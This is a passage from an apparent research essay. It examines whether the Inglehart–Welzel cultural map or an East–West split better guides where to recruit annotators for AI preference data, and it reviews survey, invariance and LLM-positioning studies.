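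A country's zone is still related to its position on the map. Inglehart and Welzel found a statistically significant relationship with at least one axis for eight of the nine zones. Catholic Europe was the exception because it lies near the middle of both axes. The strongest effect they report is a correlation of −0.74 between being a formerly communist country and self-expression values. Most zones also differed from the others after the researchers controlled for income and the kinds of jobs people do, though the English-speaking countries' lead on self-expression disappeared. Computer clustering, which groups countries without using Huntington's categories, gave roughly similar results.

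Zone names that refer to religion describe a country's history rather than the faith of its current residents. In their values, German Catholics are much closer to German Protestants than to Catholics elsewhere, and Nigerian Muslims are closer to Nigerian Christians than to Indian Muslims. Catholics recruited in Germany would therefore poorly represent Catholic Europe, at least on these two axes.

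The boundaries have also changed. Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 map has a separate African zone, while the version Tao and colleagues use has a single African-Islamic zone. If a designer gave every zone the same number of annotators, merging two zones would halve the number of annotators from their populations, even if no one's values had changed. Sampling by coordinates avoids this problem, but the designer must still decide where to divide the scale.

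### The current map and the next wave

In 2000, Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker found the same two dimensions in data that added 23 countries to the original 43, and the dimensions reappeared in the next round of surveys. Countries also tend to keep their relative positions. In the 2010 article, Inglehart and Welzel report that national scores in successive waves correlate at 0.95 for survival versus self-expression values and 0.92 for traditional versus secular-rational values. An old map is therefore a fair guide to which countries are more secular than others, but a weaker guide to their exact coordinates, because countries can shift in the same direction without changing their order.

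The latest official version is the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), released that February with a file of country coordinates from both survey programmes. The release describes a general movement towards the upper right as people become richer and better educated and live longer, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". That phrase is a value judgement, and the calculation does not depend on it. The release also describes the horizontal axis as a measure of independence from family obligations, although none of the axis's five questions mentions family. This description relies on correlations with other survey questions, such as whether people must always love and respect their parents.

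The 2023 map does not include India's most recent interviews, which took place that year and entered the data in April 2024. Other countries have gone longer without a survey. Tao and colleagues had data from 112 countries for 2005 to 2022, but only 92 countries and regions took part in the 2017–2022 round, so the newest answers from about twenty countries date from before 2017.

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024. The Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan, which runs the American part, lists the wave as planned for 2024 to 2026, but *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, gives the end of 2028 as the completion date. South Africa finished its interviews in December 2024. In a call for new research teams, the World Values Survey said it was aiming for more than 80 countries and named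 17 where interviews were under way or about to start, including Egypt, Nigeria, Pakistan and Japan. Teams in Germany, Mexico, Kazakhstan and several other countries were still looking for funding.

In Europe the two programmes are collecting data together. The first country in the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began interviewing in December 2025, with others following during 2026. In Britain, the Policy Institute at King's College London and its partners have a £1 million grant to run the 2026 survey with a random sample.

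## Does the map describe value differences better than the split?

The simplest way to compare the map with the split is to label a dozen countries Eastern or Western and see where they fall on the map. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, give coordinates for 64 societies from surveys between 1999 and 2001. Countries have mostly kept their order since then. One unit on either axis is roughly one standard deviation among countries. That round did not include Brazil, so its coordinates are a projection for 2005 from its earlier surveys.

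| Country | Usual label | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular-rational (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | East | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| China | East | −0.61 | 1.16 |
| India | East | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Indonesia | East | −0.41 | −1.05 |
| Philippines | East (disputed) | −0.11 | −1.22 |
| United States | West | 1.64 | −0.53 |
| Sweden | West | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| West Germany | West | 1.08 | 1.13 |
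| Poland | unclear | −0.56 | −0.44 |
| Brazil | unclear | 0.23 | −1.36 |
| Nigeria | unclear | 0.32 | −1.53 |
| Egypt | unclear | −0.40 | −1.57 |

Japan and the Philippines are both labelled Eastern, but the straight-line distance between them is 3.16 units, almost entirely because of the vertical axis. Japan's nearest neighbour in the table is West Germany, 0.81 away, while the nearest Eastern country, China, is 1.46 away. The two Western countries furthest apart are the United States and Sweden, at 2.21, slightly more than the distance between the United States and India (2.14).

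Poland, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, four of the twelve countries, have no obvious side in an East–West split. Poland belongs to the European Union and used to belong to the Eastern bloc, and its nearest neighbour here is India, only 0.11 away. Brazil and Nigeria are 0.19 apart. Researchers have classed the Philippines as both Western and Asian, and it falls in the Latin American zone of the 2023 map, as *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) points out. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, chose it as a country culturally close to Bangladesh. On the coordinates from around 2000, it is 0.73 from Mexico and 0.79 from Bangladesh, and using these distances doesn't require deciding which group it belongs to.

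### How much the label explains

The share of variance that a label explains on one axis is

Σ n (group average − overall average)² / Σ (country − overall average)²

where n is the number of countries in a group. For the eight labelled countries, the East–West label explains 78% of the variance in self-expression values but only 8% in secular-rational values. The five Eastern countries average 0.04 on the vertical axis and the three Western ones 0.73, a small difference in a table where scores run from −1.57 to 1.84.

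Eight hand-picked countries are weak evidence, but the same calculation can cover all 64 societies if each is classified as Western or non-Western. The result depends on whether Eastern Europe counts as Western.

| Grouping | Self-expression values | Secular-rational values |
|---|---|---|
| West = United States, Canada and 16 European societies that never had communist rule | 58% | 8% |
| West = the same 18 plus 20 formerly communist European societies | 3% | 49% |
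| Nine cultural zones | 52% | 59% |

Formerly communist countries are mostly secular and score low on self-expression. Counting them as Western lowers the West's average self-expression score from 1.31 to 0.17, close to the non-Western average, and leaves a non-Western group that is mostly religious. The figures for the nine zones are Inglehart and Welzel's estimates of each zone's typical position, based on earlier surveys. The nine zones describe differences in self-expression no better than the narrower Western label, which excludes formerly communist countries, but they describe differences on both axes reasonably well.

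These percentages measure how well the split reproduces the map, so they are not a neutral test. Evidence from outside the map's ten questions is more useful. Inglehart and Welzel used each country's earlier answers to predict how many people would call religion very important in their lives in 2005. They predicted 98% for Indonesia, 90% for the Philippines, 57% for the United States, 9% for Sweden, 5% for Japan and 2% for China. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compares survey answers with an index of what people express online and finds a similar pattern in both. Japan, China and South Korea are generally below average on religious indicators, like Germany and Britain, while India is above average, like Egypt and Nigeria. Iran and Turkey are exceptions, with below-average religious expression online but above-average scores on two of the survey questions.

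Even a single scale from collectivist to individualist has no natural dividing point between countries. The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm publishes an index that scores countries from 0 to 100 based on personal freedom, tolerance and equality. Sweden scores 76, the United States 62, Japan 60, Italy 56, Brazil 52, Poland 51, China 49 and Egypt 28. In the full index, no country is more than three points from the next.

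### Whether the answers are comparable

All of this takes the survey answers at face value, and some methodologists think that is a mistake. They usually describe a person's answer with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

A question's loading is how strongly the answer varies with the value the question is meant to measure. Its intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero on the chosen scale. Researchers can compare national averages only if both are the same in every country, a condition called strong measurement invariance. If only the loadings match, they can still compare how values relate to other things, but a difference in averages might come from the intercepts.

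Two countries can sit apart on the map because their people interpret a survey question differently. Interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted, and Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel found in 2011 that people in Confucian countries tend to have a narrower circle in mind when they answer. Suppose 30% of people in each of two countries trust strangers, but in one of them another 30% say yes because they are thinking of neighbours and colleagues. That country scores 60% and the other 30%. Using the approximate formula and rescaling described earlier, the gap would move the higher-scoring country about 0.35 map units towards self-expression, although people in both countries feel the same about strangers. If a user asked whether to lend money to someone they had met online, annotators from the higher-scoring country might well prefer the more suspicious answer.

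Two populations that report being equally happy may also mean somewhat different things by "happy". *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* found that people in more secular countries were more likely to define happiness as inner harmony, meaning or an absence of negative feelings, although these differences were small.

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the map's dimensions in 2016 with factor models that cover many countries at once. They concluded that the scores were comparable only among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. In 2018 Boris Sokolov was similarly negative about the emancipative values index, a twelve-question measure that Welzel developed from self-expression values. If they are right, the map is more trustworthy for the countries that already supply plenty of annotators than for those a designer would most like to add.

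Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues replied in 2021 that failures on these tests often reflect arithmetic rather than culture. If half of a country's people have signed a petition and only 2% accept homosexuality, the correlation between the two answers cannot exceed 0.14, even if everyone in that 2% has signed. In a country where half the people do each, it could reach 1. The questions would then fail an invariance test even if everyone understood them in the same way. They also argue that the index is a sum of parts that need not be correlated, just as a cost-of-living index includes both rent and bread whether or not their prices rise together. On this view, the index should be judged by whether national scores predict what they should. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites correlations of about 0.83 to 0.90 between self-expression values and indices of democracy.

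Bart Meuleman and colleagues, several of whom developed the criticized statistical methods, answered each point. They argued that factor models for ordered answers already deal with crowding at the end of a scale, because they assume an underlying continuous attitude and estimate where people switch from one answer to the next. Defining the index as a sum of parts makes it harder to check and needs a theoretical justification, which they thought Welzel's group had not given. They also objected that using correlations with democracy to show that scores are comparable already assumes that they are.

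The petition question illustrates that last objection. People sign more petitions where petitions are legal and common, so a score that includes them will correlate with democracy even if people in a dictatorship want just as much say. The question is also sometimes missing. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, followed 40 countries through the World Values Survey and had to drop at least one of the map's thirteen component answers for nine of them. They dropped the petition question for China, Hong Kong, Iran, Iraq and Singapore. They also dropped two items about religion for China, and the items on the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality for Egypt. The coordinates for these countries rest on fewer answers, and the missing answers are often the most revealing.

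The critics have the stronger technical argument, but failing an invariance test does not show how far a country is misplaced on the map. An error of 0.35 units would matter a great deal in a study of whether South Korea is more self-expressive than China, because the two were only 0.18 units apart on that axis around 2000. The same error would still leave Japan far from the Philippines. A recruiter can rely on the map to tell distant countries apart, as long as no important decision depends on a small difference.

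Using the split instead would not avoid the problem either. *Common and Cluster-Specific Simultaneous Component Analysis* grouped 48 countries by how people's ratings of values such as success, fun and material wealth correlate, though it did not use the map's questions. After allowing for a general tendency to rate everything highly, it found two groups. One included Egypt, Nigeria, Indonesia and the Philippines, and the other included Japan, China and India along with the United States, Germany and Brazil. The structure of people's answers does seem to vary between countries, but the boundary is not between East and West.

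### The theory behind the axes

Another objection is that the map presents one theory of history as if it were a neutral description. The names of its axes come from modernisation theory, and the World Values Survey's talk of moral progress could easily lead a reader to think that Nigeria is at an earlier stage of the same path as Sweden.

Inglehart and Welzel reject that reading. They call simple theories of economic determinism outdated, and say that a society's religious and political past keeps influencing its values long after people stop attending services. They also expected rich societies to keep moving towards the upper right of the map, but made no such prediction for poor ones. Their figures support an explanation that includes both economics and history. Income and the share of workers in industry explain 45% of the variation between countries in secular-rational values. Adding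 years of communist rule and cultural zone raises this to 80%. For self-expression values, income and the share of workers in services explain 61%, and the full model explains 84%.

They also present the theory as falsifiable. Their formulas predicted the positions of twelve societies new to the surveys with an average error of 0.34 units on each axis, compared with 0.99 from guessing the world average. That is impressive, but the task was easier than it sounds because they fitted the formulas to the same round of surveys they were predicting. Even so, the formula for self-expression missed Vietnam by 1.15 units and Sweden by 1.01.

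More recent comparisons between countries still fit the theory. A study by three physicists, described in the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* (2026), found that development rises with both sets of values. Changes within countries fit less well. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues followed from about 1999 to 2023, ten moved in a fairly straight line, four barely moved, and six (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) turned back towards where they had come from. The shape of the other twenty paths was unclear from the surveys. Daryani and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that values around the world have been growing further apart. *Can education change the world?* also found, in data on 139,991 people, that schooling widens the gap in liberal values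 between developed and developing countries.

Much of this dispute does not matter for sampling. Reversing and renaming both axes would leave every distance on the map unchanged, and a designer can recruit Nigerians because their values differ from Swedes' without taking a view on how Nigeria will develop. The theory still affects the map through the choice of questions. Researchers interested in modernisation asked about God, abortion, homosexuality and petitions, so the map shows differences on those subjects. Differences that have little to do with development were less likely to be included.

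### What two dimensions leave out

Countries close together on the map can still disagree widely. Egypt and Indonesia are only 0.52 apart, and Inglehart and Welzel projected that 98% of people in both would call religion very important. But they also projected that 95% of Egyptians and 57% of Indonesians would agree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Brazil and Nigeria, one of the closest pairs in the table, differ by 28 percentage points on the religion question and 21 on the jobs question. A designer who recruited Indonesians to cover Egypt's part of the map would get a misleading idea of Egyptians' views on women and jobs.

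Nguyen and Ahmad describe the map as a projection that loses some of the information in the answers to ten questions. It also omits anything the ten questions don't cover, including most of the seven dimensions of selfhood that Vignoles and colleagues measured. How much this matters varies by topic. In the happiness study, the map's dimensions and Hofstede's together accounted for only about a quarter of the differences between countries in how people define happiness.

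This objection applies even more strongly to the East–West split. A two-way label has one dimension with only two possible values, so it discards nearly everything the map discards and most of what the map keeps. Other frameworks that use survey answers are a better comparison for the map.

### What other frameworks would change

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, and it overlaps with the map. The other contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement) with self-transcendence (care for other people and nature), which the map barely covers. An annotator's answer to "Should I take credit for my team's work?" probably depends more on this second axis than on belief in God.

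Schwartz's framework would also change how recruitment is spread within regions. *Personal values and people's attitudes toward older adults* found that among values concerned with other people, security and benevolence scored highest in Singapore and Hong Kong, while Japanese respondents put more weight on universalism, or concern for the wider society. A designer using these scores might want annotators from all three places instead of treating one as a stand-in for the others. Data are fairly plentiful, since *Country's value priorities in health crisis* calculated scores for 89 countries from existing surveys. Those surveys used short questionnaires of 10 to 21 items, which a recruiter could also give to annotators.

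Hofstede's six dimensions include power distance, meaning how readily people accept unequal authority, and uncertainty avoidance. Sampling along these would bring in people who differ over whether an assistant should defer to a boss or give a firm answer when the facts are unclear. But each score includes a constant, and Kabir and colleagues note that the values of these constants are not public. So a designer could compare groups of annotators with each other, but could not reliably compare them with Hofstede's published country scores.

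Researchers also tend to cut Hofstede's individualism scale in two, which recreates the problem with the East–West split. *Values, Norms, and Peer Effects on Weight Status* (2017) counted countries scoring above 60 as individualistic and the rest, including Austria, Spain, Israel and Poland, as collectivistic. According to MultiLingual's *Are Belgium and the United States truly cultural neighbors*, Inglehart thought that Hofstede's individualism and the map's horizontal axis were versions of one underlying dimension, which reflects how secure people feel. If so, replacing one with the other would change a sample less than their different names suggest.

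Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Christian Welzel tried to combine the two traditions in 2018. They looked for Hofstede's dimensions in World Values Survey and European Values Study answers from nearly half a million people in 110 countries, and ended up with three: collectivism to individualism, duty to joy, and distrust to trust. The third would make the clearest difference to recruitment, because trust is the question that the Inglehart–Welzel map captures worst. People in Brazil and the Philippines report very little trust in others, while people in Sweden and China report a great deal, though there are doubts about what "most people" means in China. But if a designer divides each dimension into a high and a low half, adding a third dimension raises the number of groups from four to eight, so the same pool of annotators provides half as many per group on average.

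In 2020, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed a measure of the distance between countries that needs no axes. They took a formula geneticists use to measure how much two populations differ and applied it to about 145 questions from the World Values Survey. For each question, the distance is the variance between the two countries divided by the total variance. If 80% of one country and 20% of another say yes, and both countries count equally, the distance is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it is 0.01 / 0.25, or 0.04. Averaging over all the questions gives one number for each pair of countries. A disagreement about women's right to work therefore counts even if it is unrelated to either of the map's dimensions.

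*Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020) compares how answers are connected within each country as well as the answers themselves. If trust goes with tolerance in one country but not in another, the paper treats this as part of the cultural difference, while methodologists worried about invariance see a measurement problem.

With a table of distances, a designer could choose countries one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen. This would pick up differences that the map misses, but it would also give equal weight to every survey question, including many that have no bearing on what people want from an AI. Two countries could also be equally far from the United States for opposite reasons, so the designer could not tell from distance alone which prompts to show the people recruited there.

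## Does a country's place on the map tell you what a person there prefers?

A map can help a designer choose countries, but individual annotators may differ from their country's average. Sweden's average respondent is secular, yet a Swedish annotator may go to church every week. Inferring what an individual thinks from the average of that person's group is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were somewhat less likely than other Americans to be able to read. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

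The risk of a wrong guess depends on how much people within a country differ compared with how much countries differ from each other. The share-of-variance calculation that compared groupings of countries works for individuals too. Their total variance has two parts:

total variance = variance between country averages + average variance within countries

Suppose four people in each of two countries rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. The answers are 2, 4, 6 and 8 in country A, and 4, 6, 8 and 10 in country B. The national averages are 5 and 7, each one point from the overall average of 6, so the variance between countries is 1. Within each country, the squared distances from the national average are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which gives a variance of 5. The total variance is 6, and differences between the countries account for one sixth of it, or about 17%.

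Country B is clearly more religious on average. But a recruiter picking one person from each country could form 16 different pairs, and the person from B gives the higher rating in only 10 of them. The person from A gives the higher rating in three, and the other three are ties.

### What value surveys find

Real surveys give shares of about this size, with large differences between topics. *Progressing Discourse from “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) calculated the share for 243 questions in the latest complete round of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. On average, country explained 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 13% for the economy and 9% for science and technology. People almost everywhere consider family important, so country made very little difference to those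 answers. Country did not explain more than half the variance on any question.

The map uses questions about God and homosexuality, topics on which country matters most, but also questions about trust and the qualities children should learn, on which country matters much less. A recruiter can learn more from a person's nationality when the prompts are about prayer or sex than when they are about money or science.

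The map's coordinates explain less than nationality does, because they capture only about 71% of the variation between national averages on the map's ten questions. If nationality explains 20% of the differences between individuals on those questions, the coordinates explain about 14% (0.71 × 20%). The remaining 86% is mostly disagreement among people in the same country, along with some careless or mistaken answers.

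Broad values vary even less between countries than attitudes to particular issues do. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three large datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere highly valued autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that is shared within countries and differs between them. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values.

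Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, replied that culture belongs to groups, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to measure. They averaged people's answers within towns and regions and found that nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. They call this the "miracle of aggregation" because averaging cancels random noise, as it does in the map's national averages.

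Both results can come from the same data. In the example above, suppose each country has many towns, and each town is a random sample of 100 people from that country. The variance between town averages within a country would be 5/100, or 0.05, while the variance between countries would still be 1. Country would then explain 1/1.05, or 95%, of the variation between town averages, even though individuals would vary as much as before.

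The finding of Akaliyski and colleagues is still informative despite this arithmetic, because towns in the same country could have differed greatly and mostly did not. Recruiting from several regions of a country may therefore add less variety than a designer would expect. But averaging removes sincere disagreement along with the noise, and a preference dataset records the choices of individuals, not towns. The 17% in the example is therefore the relevant figure for guessing what the next annotator will choose.

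In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), including Akaliyski and Welzel, argue that comparing societies and comparing individuals' minds are separate fields with different principles and goals, and that confusing them has held back research. Recruiting annotators involves both kinds of comparison, since the designer has to pick countries and then people within them.

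### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, ran a separate survey that directly measured people's choices between chatbot answers, rather than their opinions about God or divorce. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race.

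A smaller exploratory study, with about 200 people per country, had helped the researchers choose what to test in the main survey. Participants picked between answers that differed in values and also wrote answers of their own. The researchers considered four contrasts: the map's two axes, individualism versus collectivism, and traditional versus progressive views of gender and family. The map's axes best distinguished people's preferences, so about 70% of the prompts in the main survey used them.

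The study used 60 prompts based on everyday uses of a chatbot, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each came with four short answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told the model to write answers reflecting different values, then selected one for each end of a dimension and one balanced answer. The fourth was the model's default answer, written without any instruction about values. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In India, half the participants read it in Hindi and half in English. Each participant saw 20 randomly selected prompts and chose a favourite answer to each.

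The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression answer as 1, a balanced answer as 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer as 0. A person's position on each of the map's axes was the average score of the answers they chose. The main analysis left out choices of the default answer. Most people were near the middle, but in all five countries a substantial share fell clearly within each of the four quadrants. For example, some Americans preferred traditional and survival-oriented answers, and some Indians preferred secular and self-expressive ones.

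The individual scores rest on very few choices, so this is weaker evidence of disagreement within countries than it looks. Of the 20 prompts an American saw, about 14 concerned the map's axes. Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time, so only five or six of those 14 produced a choice that counted. If the prompts were evenly divided between the axes, that is fewer than three choices per axis.

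With so little data, chance alone would spread people out. Someone who picked at random among the three scored answers, on three prompts per axis, would have about a 14% chance of landing inside any particular quadrant and about a 45% chance of landing exactly on a dividing line. So even a population with no stable preferences would have people in every quadrant, with most of them near the middle. To separate real differences from chance, researchers would have to check whether people who choose the traditional answer to one prompt tend to do so on others.

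The comparison between countries does not have this problem, because random choices cancel out when averaged over 3,000 people. Zhang and colleagues found that the distributions in the five countries were very similar, and that the map's dimensions did not explain differences between countries on these prompts. This is surprising for anyone planning to recruit by map position, because the United States and India are far apart on the map, almost entirely on the survival versus self-expression axis.

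Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too ordinary for national differences to appear. The map comes from questions about God, abortion and national pride, while many of their participants were choosing a travel tip or a news summary. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the large differences between topics that Palikot and colleagues found. If so, a designer who wants to capture the differences on the map needs prompts that bring them out.

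Leaving out the default answers may also have hidden a difference between countries. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, French participants 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The default answers mostly leaned towards self-expression on the map's horizontal axis, where the United States, Brazil and India come in the same order. Some of this gap could therefore reflect the values that the map measures, but it could equally reflect the quality of the translations or a dislike of answers that seemed to be making a point. Including the default choices shifted scores towards self-expression, though every country still had a sizeable group on the survival side.

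Five countries are also too few to test the map well. Even a correlation of 0.85 between their positions and their average preferences would not be statistically significant. The survey had no country in the secular, survival-oriented part of the map, where China is, and none in Africa. Brazil and Nigeria are close together on the map, which implies that Nigerians should choose much as Brazilians do, but the survey included no Nigerians to test this. Participants also judged answers to other people's questions. Someone who actually needs advice on talking to their mother may care more than a participant would about whether the advice respects her authority.

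### How much country explains in Europe

Nationality plays a bigger role when the set of countries is larger. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a Ghent University study, used answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The answers came from the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covers subjects such as trust, climate change, gay rights and personal values. The researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions, repeating each one 20 times and keeping the most common answer.

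They then scored how well each person agreed with each model. For one question, the score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

On a scale from 0 to 10, which has eleven possible answers, a person who answers 8 when the model's answer is 5 scores 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. Each person's alignment score with a model is the average over all the questions that every model answered. The models' average scores across the whole sample ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

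Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in these scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 to 22% for the other eight models. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income, occupation, age and religion, together explained about as much or less. Country and these characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so most of the variation was still unexplained for every model.

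The differences between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to have the same mix of people as the whole survey, so the gaps did not come from some countries having more graduates or fewer believers. The largest was 0.09, between Sweden, whose people agreed with the models most, and Bulgaria, whose people agreed least. By comparison, the largest gap between groups on any personal characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Orthodox Christians.

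Personal characteristics still added a good deal, which seems to conflict with the claim by Akaliyski and colleagues that such categories add very little once nationality is known. But Akaliyski's team was looking for the cultural values of nations, while the Ghent team was predicting the scores of individuals, so the Ghent result is more relevant to recruiting individuals. It suggests that a sample of Swedish graduates would misrepresent Sweden, even though Sweden as a whole differs from Bulgaria.

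The choice of questions also mattered here. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, which ask how much respondents resemble a person described in a sentence or two. Country then explained much less for most of the models, though not for Claude Opus 4.6. People in different European countries may hold similar basic values and still disagree about adoption by gay couples or the future of the European Union, partly because their politics and news differ.

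An alignment score measures what people think only indirectly. If a model answers 5, someone who answers 2 and someone who answers 8 get the same score, although they disagree with each other more than either does with the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the middle of the scale, so their scores partly measure how moderate a person's answers are. The percentages therefore describe who agrees with these ten models, which is not quite the same as how far Europeans' values differ. They also don't show how much nationality explains between countries as far apart as Sweden and Nigeria, where it might explain more.

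### Using values instead of nationality

If nationality is a rough guide to a person's values, asking people about their values directly should work better. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with simulated respondents in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They turned real people's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into short written descriptions. A model read one person's description and answered other World Values Survey questions in the role of that person. The researchers averaged the model's answers over many such people to predict a national answer, then compared it with the real one.

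The comparison covered ten countries, nine of them from the outer edge of the map, and used twelve models. Describing a person's values usually gave more accurate predictions than naming the country or describing the person's age, gender and education. The improvement was largest for countries that models tend to represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality made a large difference to predictions from demographics but only a modest one to predictions from values. Much of what a model could infer from the word "Ghanaian" was apparently already in the person's answers about religion, authority and trust.

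The result supports using the map's questions more than using a country's average position on the map. It shows that the varied answers of individual Ghanaians contain useful information about other Ghanaian opinions. But the test measured errors in national averages, so it doesn't show how well a value profile predicts one person's answer. The respondents were also simulated by models, which may rely on stereotypes about how religious people think. Nobody in the study chose between two chatbot responses, so we don't yet know whether ten survey answers would predict an annotator's choices better than nationality would.

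### Does nationality leave a trace in the model?

Annotators from different countries might also influence a model in ways unrelated to the topics they discuss. Researchers at Stanford looked for this effect in PRISM, the dataset in which people rated answers in their own conversations. They selected participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and kept only conversations for which PRISM had not asked people to discuss values or controversies. For each country, they built about 600 pairs of a person's highest-rated and lowest-rated answers and used them to train a separate copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with DPO.

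The Chilean-trained model did not give more Chilean answers to opinion surveys, which it should have done if national values come through in neutral conversations. The researchers compared all four models with public opinion in each country, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The American and British models matched their own countries better than the other three by about 0.02, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries worse, by 0.03 and 0.02. None of these differences was statistically reliable. All four models were closer to American and British opinion (about 0.74) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72), which suggests that the starting model's leanings outweighed anything it learned from the annotators.

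The training did leave slight differences in style. The American-trained model's writing had more colons and a somewhat wider vocabulary, and the British-trained model's had more questions. But a classifier that used 22 such features to distinguish the two models' writing was right only 52.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and its accuracy varied widely between test batches.

A larger test might find an effect, since this one used only 600 pairs of data and a model with half a billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant has. But the result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference tuning changes a model's opinions less when both answers express nearly the same values. A designer who recruits in Chile and Mexico but collects only neutral conversations has little reason to expect Chilean or Mexican values in the finished model.

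## What if the answers people choose between are all alike?

Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, which a model usually writes. If those answers all express similar values, recruiting people from every part of the map will not reveal what those people disagree about. How serious this is depends on how much answers vary between models and between one model's attempts at the same question.

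### Where models fall on the map

In a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models' answers put them near English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Tao and colleagues attributed this to the training data and called for tests of openly available models and of different prompt wordings.

Nguyen and Ahmad ran those tests on twelve models in 2026. They told each model that it was "an average human being", using ten variations of the phrase, and averaged the resulting positions. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map.

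| Model | Developer's base | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular-rational (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
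| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All ten models are in the self-expression half of the map, including the four Chinese-made ones, although China itself is on the survival side. The models differ more on the vertical axis, where four are on the traditional side and the two smallest Qwen models are so secular that they did not fit on Nguyen and Ahmad's chart. The average of the ten, (2.97, 0.59), is close to the (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad take from Tao and colleagues as a reference point. But that average combines very different vertical scores, and the two studies' maps are scaled differently, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

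Of the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT-7B, a Saudi-Chinese model built for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. AceGPT would have been the best test of whether training on a region's language moves a model towards that region's values.

### How steady the positions are

A model may give different answers when someone asks the same question twice or rewords the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad compared this instability with the differences between models. For each model and question, they calculated

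noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread across models

Each spread is a standard deviation. The spread across repeats comes from ten runs of an identical prompt, and the spread across wordings comes from 30 versions of the instructions, ten each in a neutral, friendly and combative tone. The spread across models is calculated from their average answers to the question. Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a spread of 0.5 across repeats and 1.2 across wordings, while the models' averages have a spread of 1.6. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.2) / 1.6, or 1.06. Any ratio above 1 fails, because one round of questions would not be enough to reliably distinguish this model from a typical one.

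Of the 117 model-question pairs that produced usable answers, 49 (42%) failed. Yi-6B failed on nine of ten questions, GPT-4o on six and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one. Models did worst on the abortion question. A model could also pass with unstable answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the homosexuality question, where 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer.

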